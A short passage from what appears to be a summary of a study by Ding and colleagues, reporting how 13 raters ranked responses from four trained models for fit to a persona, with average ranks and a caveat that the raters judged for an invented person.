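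Ding and colleagues also had 13 people rank responses from four trained models by how well each suited a given persona. On 96 selected cases, the welfare-aware model had an average rank of 2.30 (1 is best), compared with 2.31 for the model trained on every label and 2.75 for the one trained on random questions. The raters were judging on behalf of an invented person, so their rankings don't show whether real people would feel better represented.
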